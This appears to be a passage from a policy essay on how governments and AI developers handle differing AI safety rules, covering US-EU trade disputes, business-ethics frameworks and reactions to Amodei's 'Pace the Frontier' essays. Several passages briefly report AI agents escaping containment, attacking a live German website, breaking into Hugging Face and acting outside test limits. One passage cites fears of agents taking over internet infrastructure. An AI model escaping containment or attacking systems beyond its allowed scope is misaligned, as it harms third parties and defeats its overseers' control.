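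The United States, which has lighter AI rules than the European Union, has been pressing the EU to loosen its rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised European rules for online platforms. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Ten days after Vance's speech, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies.

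In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission opposing a draft code of practice on how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission published the final code in July anyway.

In August 2025, the United States and the European Union promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". European officials insisted they had not agreed to change their digital laws. Days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. The dispute grew worse in December, when the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million. The US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, as a possible target. The State Department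 also imposed entry bans on four campaigners and on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped shape the digital rules.

Critics in these disputes repeatedly object that European rules cost American companies money and single them out, and that the rules lead to censorship. If the censorship objection is right, Europe protects people less well than the United States from government control of speech. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama make a careful case for this objection. They compared six major AI powers and ranked the United States best at protecting speech and China worst. They argue that the EU's duties to reduce "negative effects on society as a whole" are so vague that companies may suppress lawful political speech to be safe.

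The argument can't justify everything American officials have demanded. It doesn't apply to a rule that makes developers test whether a model can help build a biological weapon. X was fined for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and restricting researchers' access to data, not for failing to remove posts. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also criticise the White House's order against "woke AI" and several American states' laws on political deepfakes. An official who objects only to the European rules is applying the argument selectively.

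A tariff threat meant to make Europe relax its AI rules is harder to defend than a threat meant to stop a dangerous release. The AI Act mainly protects people in Europe, and stricter testing there doesn't endanger Americans' lives. The Act does impose costs on American developers, and the United States can reasonably negotiate over them, but those costs are less serious than a hospital losing its computers.

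The effect of the American threats is uncertain. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but many Europeans also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that businesses needed were late. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models in the same way, although these fall mostly on American developers, and the Commission's power to enforce them began as planned in August 2026. If American threats had been the main cause of the delay, the EU would probably have eased those duties first.

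The Commission may soon use its new powers. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The Next Web reported that by mid-October, after the two companies' agents had escaped, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Europeans have a direct interest in the answers. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. The AI Act may not cover what happened, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to this sort of testing. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent attacking a live website is being tested in those conditions, even if nobody intended it.

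An investigation would be self-protection rather than pressure on Washington, since the Commission would want better containment whether or not Congress passed a law. It also wouldn't amount to tolerating American rules, because the Commission would be refusing to rely on them where Europeans are at risk. American officials might still see an attack on American companies. The Commission could respond by showing that it asks other developers the same questions. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund. Moonshot may deserve different treatment, since British testers were responsible for the faulty containment in its case, but the Commission would find it hard to explain ignoring a similar failure at Mistral.

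### Countries without leading developers

Most governments can decide how people use AI within their borders, what their own agencies buy, and which international bodies they support, but they can't inspect a frontier developer or stop it from training a model.

Some governments have set out their approach to AI through regional frameworks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide for companies in February 2024, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy a few months later. Southeast Asian governments could have followed the EU's stricter model. Reuters reported in October 2023 that European officials were touring Asia to persuade governments to do so, and that the draft Southeast Asian guide was more business-friendly. The European campaign put only mild pressure on Southeast Asian governments, and they resisted it with few consequences. Their guide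 was a choice about their own rules, so we can't infer from it whether they thought the EU's rules were too strict for Europeans.

Purchasing and market decisions affect foreign developers more immediately. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app while it examined how the company handled personal data. It found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to another Chinese company without users' consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its practices, and the regulator made no demands of the Chinese government.

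Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices the same month, partly because a foreign government might order the company to hand over data. No developer can rule out such an order, so a ban on these grounds can be protective even if the company can do nothing to end it. The ban is also narrow, since Australians can still use the app at home and China does not have to change its laws.

Governments also choose between coalitions. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, while nine countries signed the American supply-chain agreement. Membership is poor evidence of what a government thinks about safety rules, because a country may join the Chinese organisation for cheap models or the American agreement for chips and still dislike how its partner regulates developers.

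Pakistan is a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation. Its foreign minister told the Security Council in September that keeping human judgement and control over AI was the top priority. Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few closed models. A government can sincerely hold both views, because a country with no frontier developer may see little benefit in rules that make AI safer but reserve it for rich countries.

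Countries without leading AI developers have more influence at the United Nations, where each has one vote in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American opposition. Neither body can make the United States or China change its law. By voting for them, governments supported public scrutiny of every country's rules, which is closer to criticism than coercion. The votes don't show whether the same governments would be as restrained if they had leading developers of their own.

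### Telling safety from advantage

Security, trade and technological rivalry explain many of these measures better than concern about weak safety rules does. The measures may still be justified, but they are hard to interpret because different motives often produce the same action.

A government's action is weak evidence of its purpose when other purposes could easily have led to the same action. Suppose an observer thinks safety and technological advantage are equally likely to be the main purpose of American chip controls. The United States then tightens the controls. The observer judges that tightening was 60% likely if the purpose was safety and 90% likely if it was advantage. The probability of a safety purpose falls only from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%.

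Now suppose the United States never offers to relax the controls in return for better testing. The observer thinks the lack of an offer was 30% likely if the purpose was safety and 95% likely if it was the other one. The probability of a safety purpose falls again, to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.855), or about 17%. The percentages are invented, and real governments have more than one purpose. But the lack of an offer is much more informative than the tightening, because a government mainly worried about testing would have had good reason to make one.

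The use of trade negotiators for the AI talks is weaker evidence of a focus on trade than it seems. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted in May that the dialogue would lean towards trade and export controls because trade negotiators were handling AI. But it also gave a practical reason for using them: they already met often and had a stable channel. The two countries' announcements in September and November were mostly about incidents and military decisions.

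What each government is willing to trade away would be more revealing. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If Washington granted them in return for farm purchases, with no conditions on testing, it would be hard to believe that the controls had been mainly about safety. If Washington offered chips in return for inspections and Beijing refused, there would be more reason to doubt Beijing's commitment to safety. Similarly, if the Commission dropped an investigation, that would be consistent with a concern for safety if the reason was that OpenAI had fixed its containment, but not if it was lower steel tariffs.

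Beijing's support for open models needs the same scrutiny, because it helps Chinese companies win users abroad as well as giving poorer countries access to AI. Xi said in July that AI must remain secure and under human control, and some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models if they became dangerous. If Chinese regulators stopped a leading developer from publishing a popular model because it had failed a test for biological misuse, they would be giving up influence and sales for safety. American officials could learn more from that decision than from another joint statement.

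The incident channel could provide similar evidence about both governments. Each would gain from reporting the other's failures, whatever its motives, but reporting that one of its own developers had lost control of a model could embarrass the company and help a rival. A government that reported such a failure promptly, before the news leaked, would give the other a good reason to believe its next warning.

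## What AI developers owe and do where rules differ

A developer that sells in dozens of countries has to decide how to behave where the law requires little. Suppose a company based in state A wants to release a model that it suspects could help people break into hospital networks, and it wants to do so in state B, where no law requires safety tests. It could skip the tests, as B's law allows, run the tests A's law requires, or follow a standard that applies everywhere. Business ethicists debated this choice long before AI, mostly in cases involving factories, pesticides and bribes.

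### Three answers from business ethics

A company that follows only local law may release the model untested. But a law that doesn't require tests rarely forbids them, so a developer can usually test anyway without overriding anyone's decision. This weakens the usual argument for following only local law, that foreign companies shouldn't impose their values on the people of B. That argument has some force where B's law forbids what the company would like to do. B's legislators may never have considered whether to require tests, in which case the lack of a requirement doesn't show that people in B accept the risk. B's legislators also don't represent patients in a third country.

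Keeping home standards would give people in B the same protection as people in A, but the level of protection depends on the company's home country. No American federal law requires a developer to test a model for hacking ability, so an American company could follow federal standards and still release a model without that test. Home rules can also work poorly abroad. For example, a developer that tests its model's refusals only in English may not notice that the model helps attackers who write in Vietnamese.

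Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, in *Ties That Bind* (1999), propose a universal minimum with room for local variation above it. Like Rawls, they ask what terms people would agree to in advance, but they ask it about economic life. They think people would give each community a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms, as long as its members can speak up or leave. A community's norm would bind people only if it didn't violate a "hypernorm", a principle basic enough to judge all other norms by. Donaldson and Dunfee add rules of thumb for conflicts between acceptable norms. One is that a community's own norms govern its internal dealings, provided those dealings do no significant harm to outsiders.

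That proviso settles much of the hospital case. The victims could live anywhere, so B's free space doesn't include letting the company release the model unchecked. B could still set its own rules on political content, children's accounts or the storage of personal data, and the company should normally follow them.

The minimum's exact requirements are harder to state. Donaldson and Dunfee tell managers to presume that a principle is a hypernorm if at least two kinds of evidence support it, such as global industry standards, international bodies or the major religions. The principle that companies shouldn't knowingly expose strangers to a serious risk of death easily meets this test, but the principle that outsiders should test every frontier model before release probably doesn't yet. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 are some evidence of an industry standard, but only for publishing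 a safety framework.

Donaldson's earlier book, *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), has a useful test for cases where a country accepts more risk because it is poor. A manager should ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their country were equally poor. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice one time in twenty might be unacceptable in a city full of doctors but a great help in a district with none. This test can't excuse the hacking model, because a hospital has no reason to accept attacks on its computers just because it is poor.

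The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also set a minimum. They aren't binding on companies, but under them a company is responsible for respecting human rights whether or not the local government meets its own duties. A company should assess the harm it might do, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and tell the public what it has done. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited. A developer would therefore have to examine the danger before publishing model weights, since it can't recall them afterward.

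Neither approach sets a standard for how good a developer's tests must be. The developer picks the test and profits if the model passes, and in B nobody else will check.

### How developers handle different rules

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are structured much like a universal minimum standard. They list dangerous abilities and the safeguards needed for any model that has them, whatever the country. This suits the companies commercially, since each would rather sell one model everywhere. But each company sets its own minimum and can lower it, as all three did when they weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

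Other decisions vary by country. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people, the social network X said it would block such requests in places where the images were illegal. This policy followed local law, but it left people in other countries with less protection from the same tool. Meta has withheld products from places with strict rules. Its 2025 terms for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, gave people and companies based in the EU no licence for the models that handle images as well as text. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation when it held back an earlier model.

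In 2025, developers chose publicly whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

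The Act still applies to both companies, and the Commission can now enforce it against signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing the code hasn't shielded companies from scrutiny, since the Commission's planned investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. Signing is also weak evidence of good practice. Mistral signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, yet both failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Meta's refusal to sign did not breach toleration, because a company may decline a voluntary code and argue that it is a bad one.

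American developers also refuse to serve some countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* warns that anyone who uses its API from an unlisted place may lose their account, and China is not on the list. OpenAI began enforcing this rule against Chinese software developers in July 2024 without giving a specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. China had long blocked ChatGPT.

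Afghanistan and Chad are on the list, so weak AI safety rules can't be what keeps a country off it. Anthropic is more open about its reasons. Its terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate. So in September 2025 it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, RTÉ reported. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, presented the company as the only one with such a worldwide bar.

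Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese firms would make as much sense if China had the strictest AI testing in the world. The ban therefore isn't pressure on China's safety regime, and Anthropic could tolerate that regime while keeping the ban. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

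Refusing to serve a country may not make anyone safer from misuse. RTÉ notes that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models, and that some people in China still reach American models through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Under the UN principles, a company considering leaving a country should weigh the harm its departure might do. Here, that harm would include sending users to models that had weaker safeguards, based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

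In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a national industry alliance, pledging to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. China's main rules on generative AI don't extend to protecting people abroad, so developers mostly decide for themselves how to do that. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, while Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days of the model's simulated network attack. Moonshot later restricted the use of Kimi for hacking, but those restrictions can't bind people who run their own copies.

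Finally, developers lobby. In a 2025 submission on the Biden administration's rules for exporting AI chips, Anthropic asked for changes that would further limit China's access and for a crackdown on smuggling. Semafor reported that Microsoft and Nvidia took a different view of chip controls. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computing power around the world. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers. Each company's position matched its interests. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but outsiders learn little about chip controls from a company's support or opposition.

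### Amodei's three steps

The most discussed attempt by a developer to influence governments in 2026 was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face over the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's machinery. He proposed three steps, which countries and companies could take out of order:

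1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
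3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because competitors who agree to slow down together look much like a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption could also help the leading companies keep out newcomers. If a government set the limits, the companies would need private agreements less.

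The third step matters more than its place in the list suggests. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. IFP estimates that lead at about eight months. If both figures are right, democracies can gain the time he wants only with China's cooperation or a bigger lead.

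Amodei called for both export controls on China and coordination with it on AI safety. His September essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), combined the two requests by restating the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had announced in September. He rejected a complete pause, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

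The sequel is mostly about American law and proposes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, government power to block dangerous training or releases, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period itself, and it had already delayed one training run by six weeks.

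*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to one training run gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group considers all these estimates very uncertain.

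By these estimates, the United States could adopt the waiting period alone and keep some of an eight-month lead, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject it. But the time gained is well short of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require a deal with China. He proposes that American companies pause their AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and resume only if negotiations fail.

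*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) supports Amodei's pairing of a slowdown with chip controls. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more of them. On this view, a delay of a few months would do the United States little harm as long as the controls work. The argument therefore makes an American slowdown depend on the controls, but it doesn't give China a reason to slow down too.

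### How developers and governments responded

American rivals backed the September essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already each published a plan by mid-July. All three called for independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

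By 30 November their proposals had become more specific and less alike. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what the companies published that day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, which would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Such a pact would have to include China, but much of Amodei's plan could start without China.

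The White House was hostile at first. On 14 September Donald Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). David Sacks, by then a former AI adviser to Trump, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law. After the November essay he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit one's own company. He argued that the makers of small custom models can't absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits as large companies can. A law can meet much of this objection by applying only above a size threshold, as California's does. But VandeHei and Allen point out that small models carry risks too, especially those that people can download and alter.

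In China, the best-reported replies came from officials and researchers rather than from developers such as DeepSeek. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Amodei of fearmongering. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy, just as the president was attacking calls for a slowdown.

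The state-run *Global Times* interviewed Chinese researchers who had more precise complaints. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both observations are accurate. Amodei could reply that the controls are insurance in case talks fail. But if they stay in place whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by slowing down and would be agreeing to remain behind.

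Amodei's language may have discouraged cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would agree to talks after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. Leaders may be less sensitive to such descriptions than the ordinary people in the study, though they have to explain their agreements to the public. The Chinese government has also shown some concern about AI risks. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the head of its Ministry of State Security had just called for a system for managing these risks to be built faster.

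In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies avoid and, if they survived those, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers, and that one country can lead in models while another leads in robots. He also finds it odd that an essay about AI escaping human control assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. That objection isn't quite fair, since Amodei mentions both possibilities. But the point about drones and robots is a good reason to ask which abilities a lead would have to cover before it justified any particular restriction.

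Another criticism concerns who belongs in the coalition. In an earlier policy essay, published in June, Amodei proposed that the United States and its allies coordinate their AI rules, share chips among themselves and tighten controls on everyone else, according to a summary by Fudan University. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) replied that a pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. He argued that inspectors need access wherever the dangerous work happens, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. He was also troubled that developing countries, which have weaker hospitals and cyber defences, appeared in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.

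The September essay moved partly toward Ryan's position by adding a step for authoritarian governments, but democracies would still write the first set of rules. That is a sensible start if the leading developers are mostly in democracies and the danger is close, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement. Ryan concedes that verification is difficult, since talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, and concludes that countries should start working on it early.

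### Whether a company may press a state

A company can tolerate a state's AI rules in the ordinary sense of the word. An American developer does this if it thinks another country's rules are too weak but sells there, applies its own tests and doesn't campaign against the rules. It has some power to interfere, because it could withdraw or publicise its complaint. A Chinese developer that dislikes Beijing's content rules has little choice about them, so it endures them rather than tolerating them. It also takes part in the censorship by applying the rules, which an outsider who tolerated them would not do.

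Pressing a state for change is more controversial. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues that people like Amodei should not set the pace of AI at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and would give way if they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. (Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying that the company had too much safety work to do.)

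Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that evaluators paid a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid the same as employees will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

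Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's September essay already asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. In the sequel, Amodei proposes letting the government block models, and he opposes both weaker liability for AI companies and a federal law that broadly overrides state laws, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic has since given six staff of the evaluator METR access as embedded evaluators, and its October announcement says that it can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. None of this resolves Karpf's worry about evaluators' pay and careers. A regulator could address it by choosing and paying the evaluators and barring them from working for the company for some years afterwards.

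Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that nobody elected Amodei and that an executive who announces a "hawkish position on China" can complicate the work of people who have a mandate. The commerce ministry's reaction shows how that can happen. The researcher Liu Shaoshan argued in the *Global Times* that once people treat AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business. Foreign governments will then read its statements as signs of its government's intentions.

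It would still be worse if developers kept quiet, because they know things about unreleased models that no government does. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. A company that learned its model was unsafe and said nothing would violate the UN principles' requirement to report the dangers it creates.

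A company's standing therefore depends on what it asks for. It has every right to warn any government about a danger and to show its evidence. It may also argue for laws that would bind itself, as a bank or a drug company may, and legislators can take its self-interest into account. Its claim is weakest when it asks its own government to use public power against another country. Most of the harm from tighter chip controls would fall on Chinese companies and their customers, who have no vote in Washington, and Anthropic would face weaker competition. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three chip bills. They may be good policy, but Congress should get its evidence for them from people who don't compete with Chinese developers. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that the company's papers on China show unfounded confidence and little willingness to consider contrary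 evidence.

Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reasonably does not treat the executives as insincere, but lists competitive, financial and political motives alongside their fears. Because the same proposals so often serve both, it helps to look at who bears the burden of each one. Chip controls place no direct burden on Anthropic and may even leave more chips for it to buy. Embedded evaluators take away some of its secrecy, and the delayed training run and the bar on Chinese-owned customers lose it time and revenue. The 14-day waiting period is a real burden too, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He can fairly say that a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its rivals, but a Chinese developer could say the same if he asked it to slow down first.
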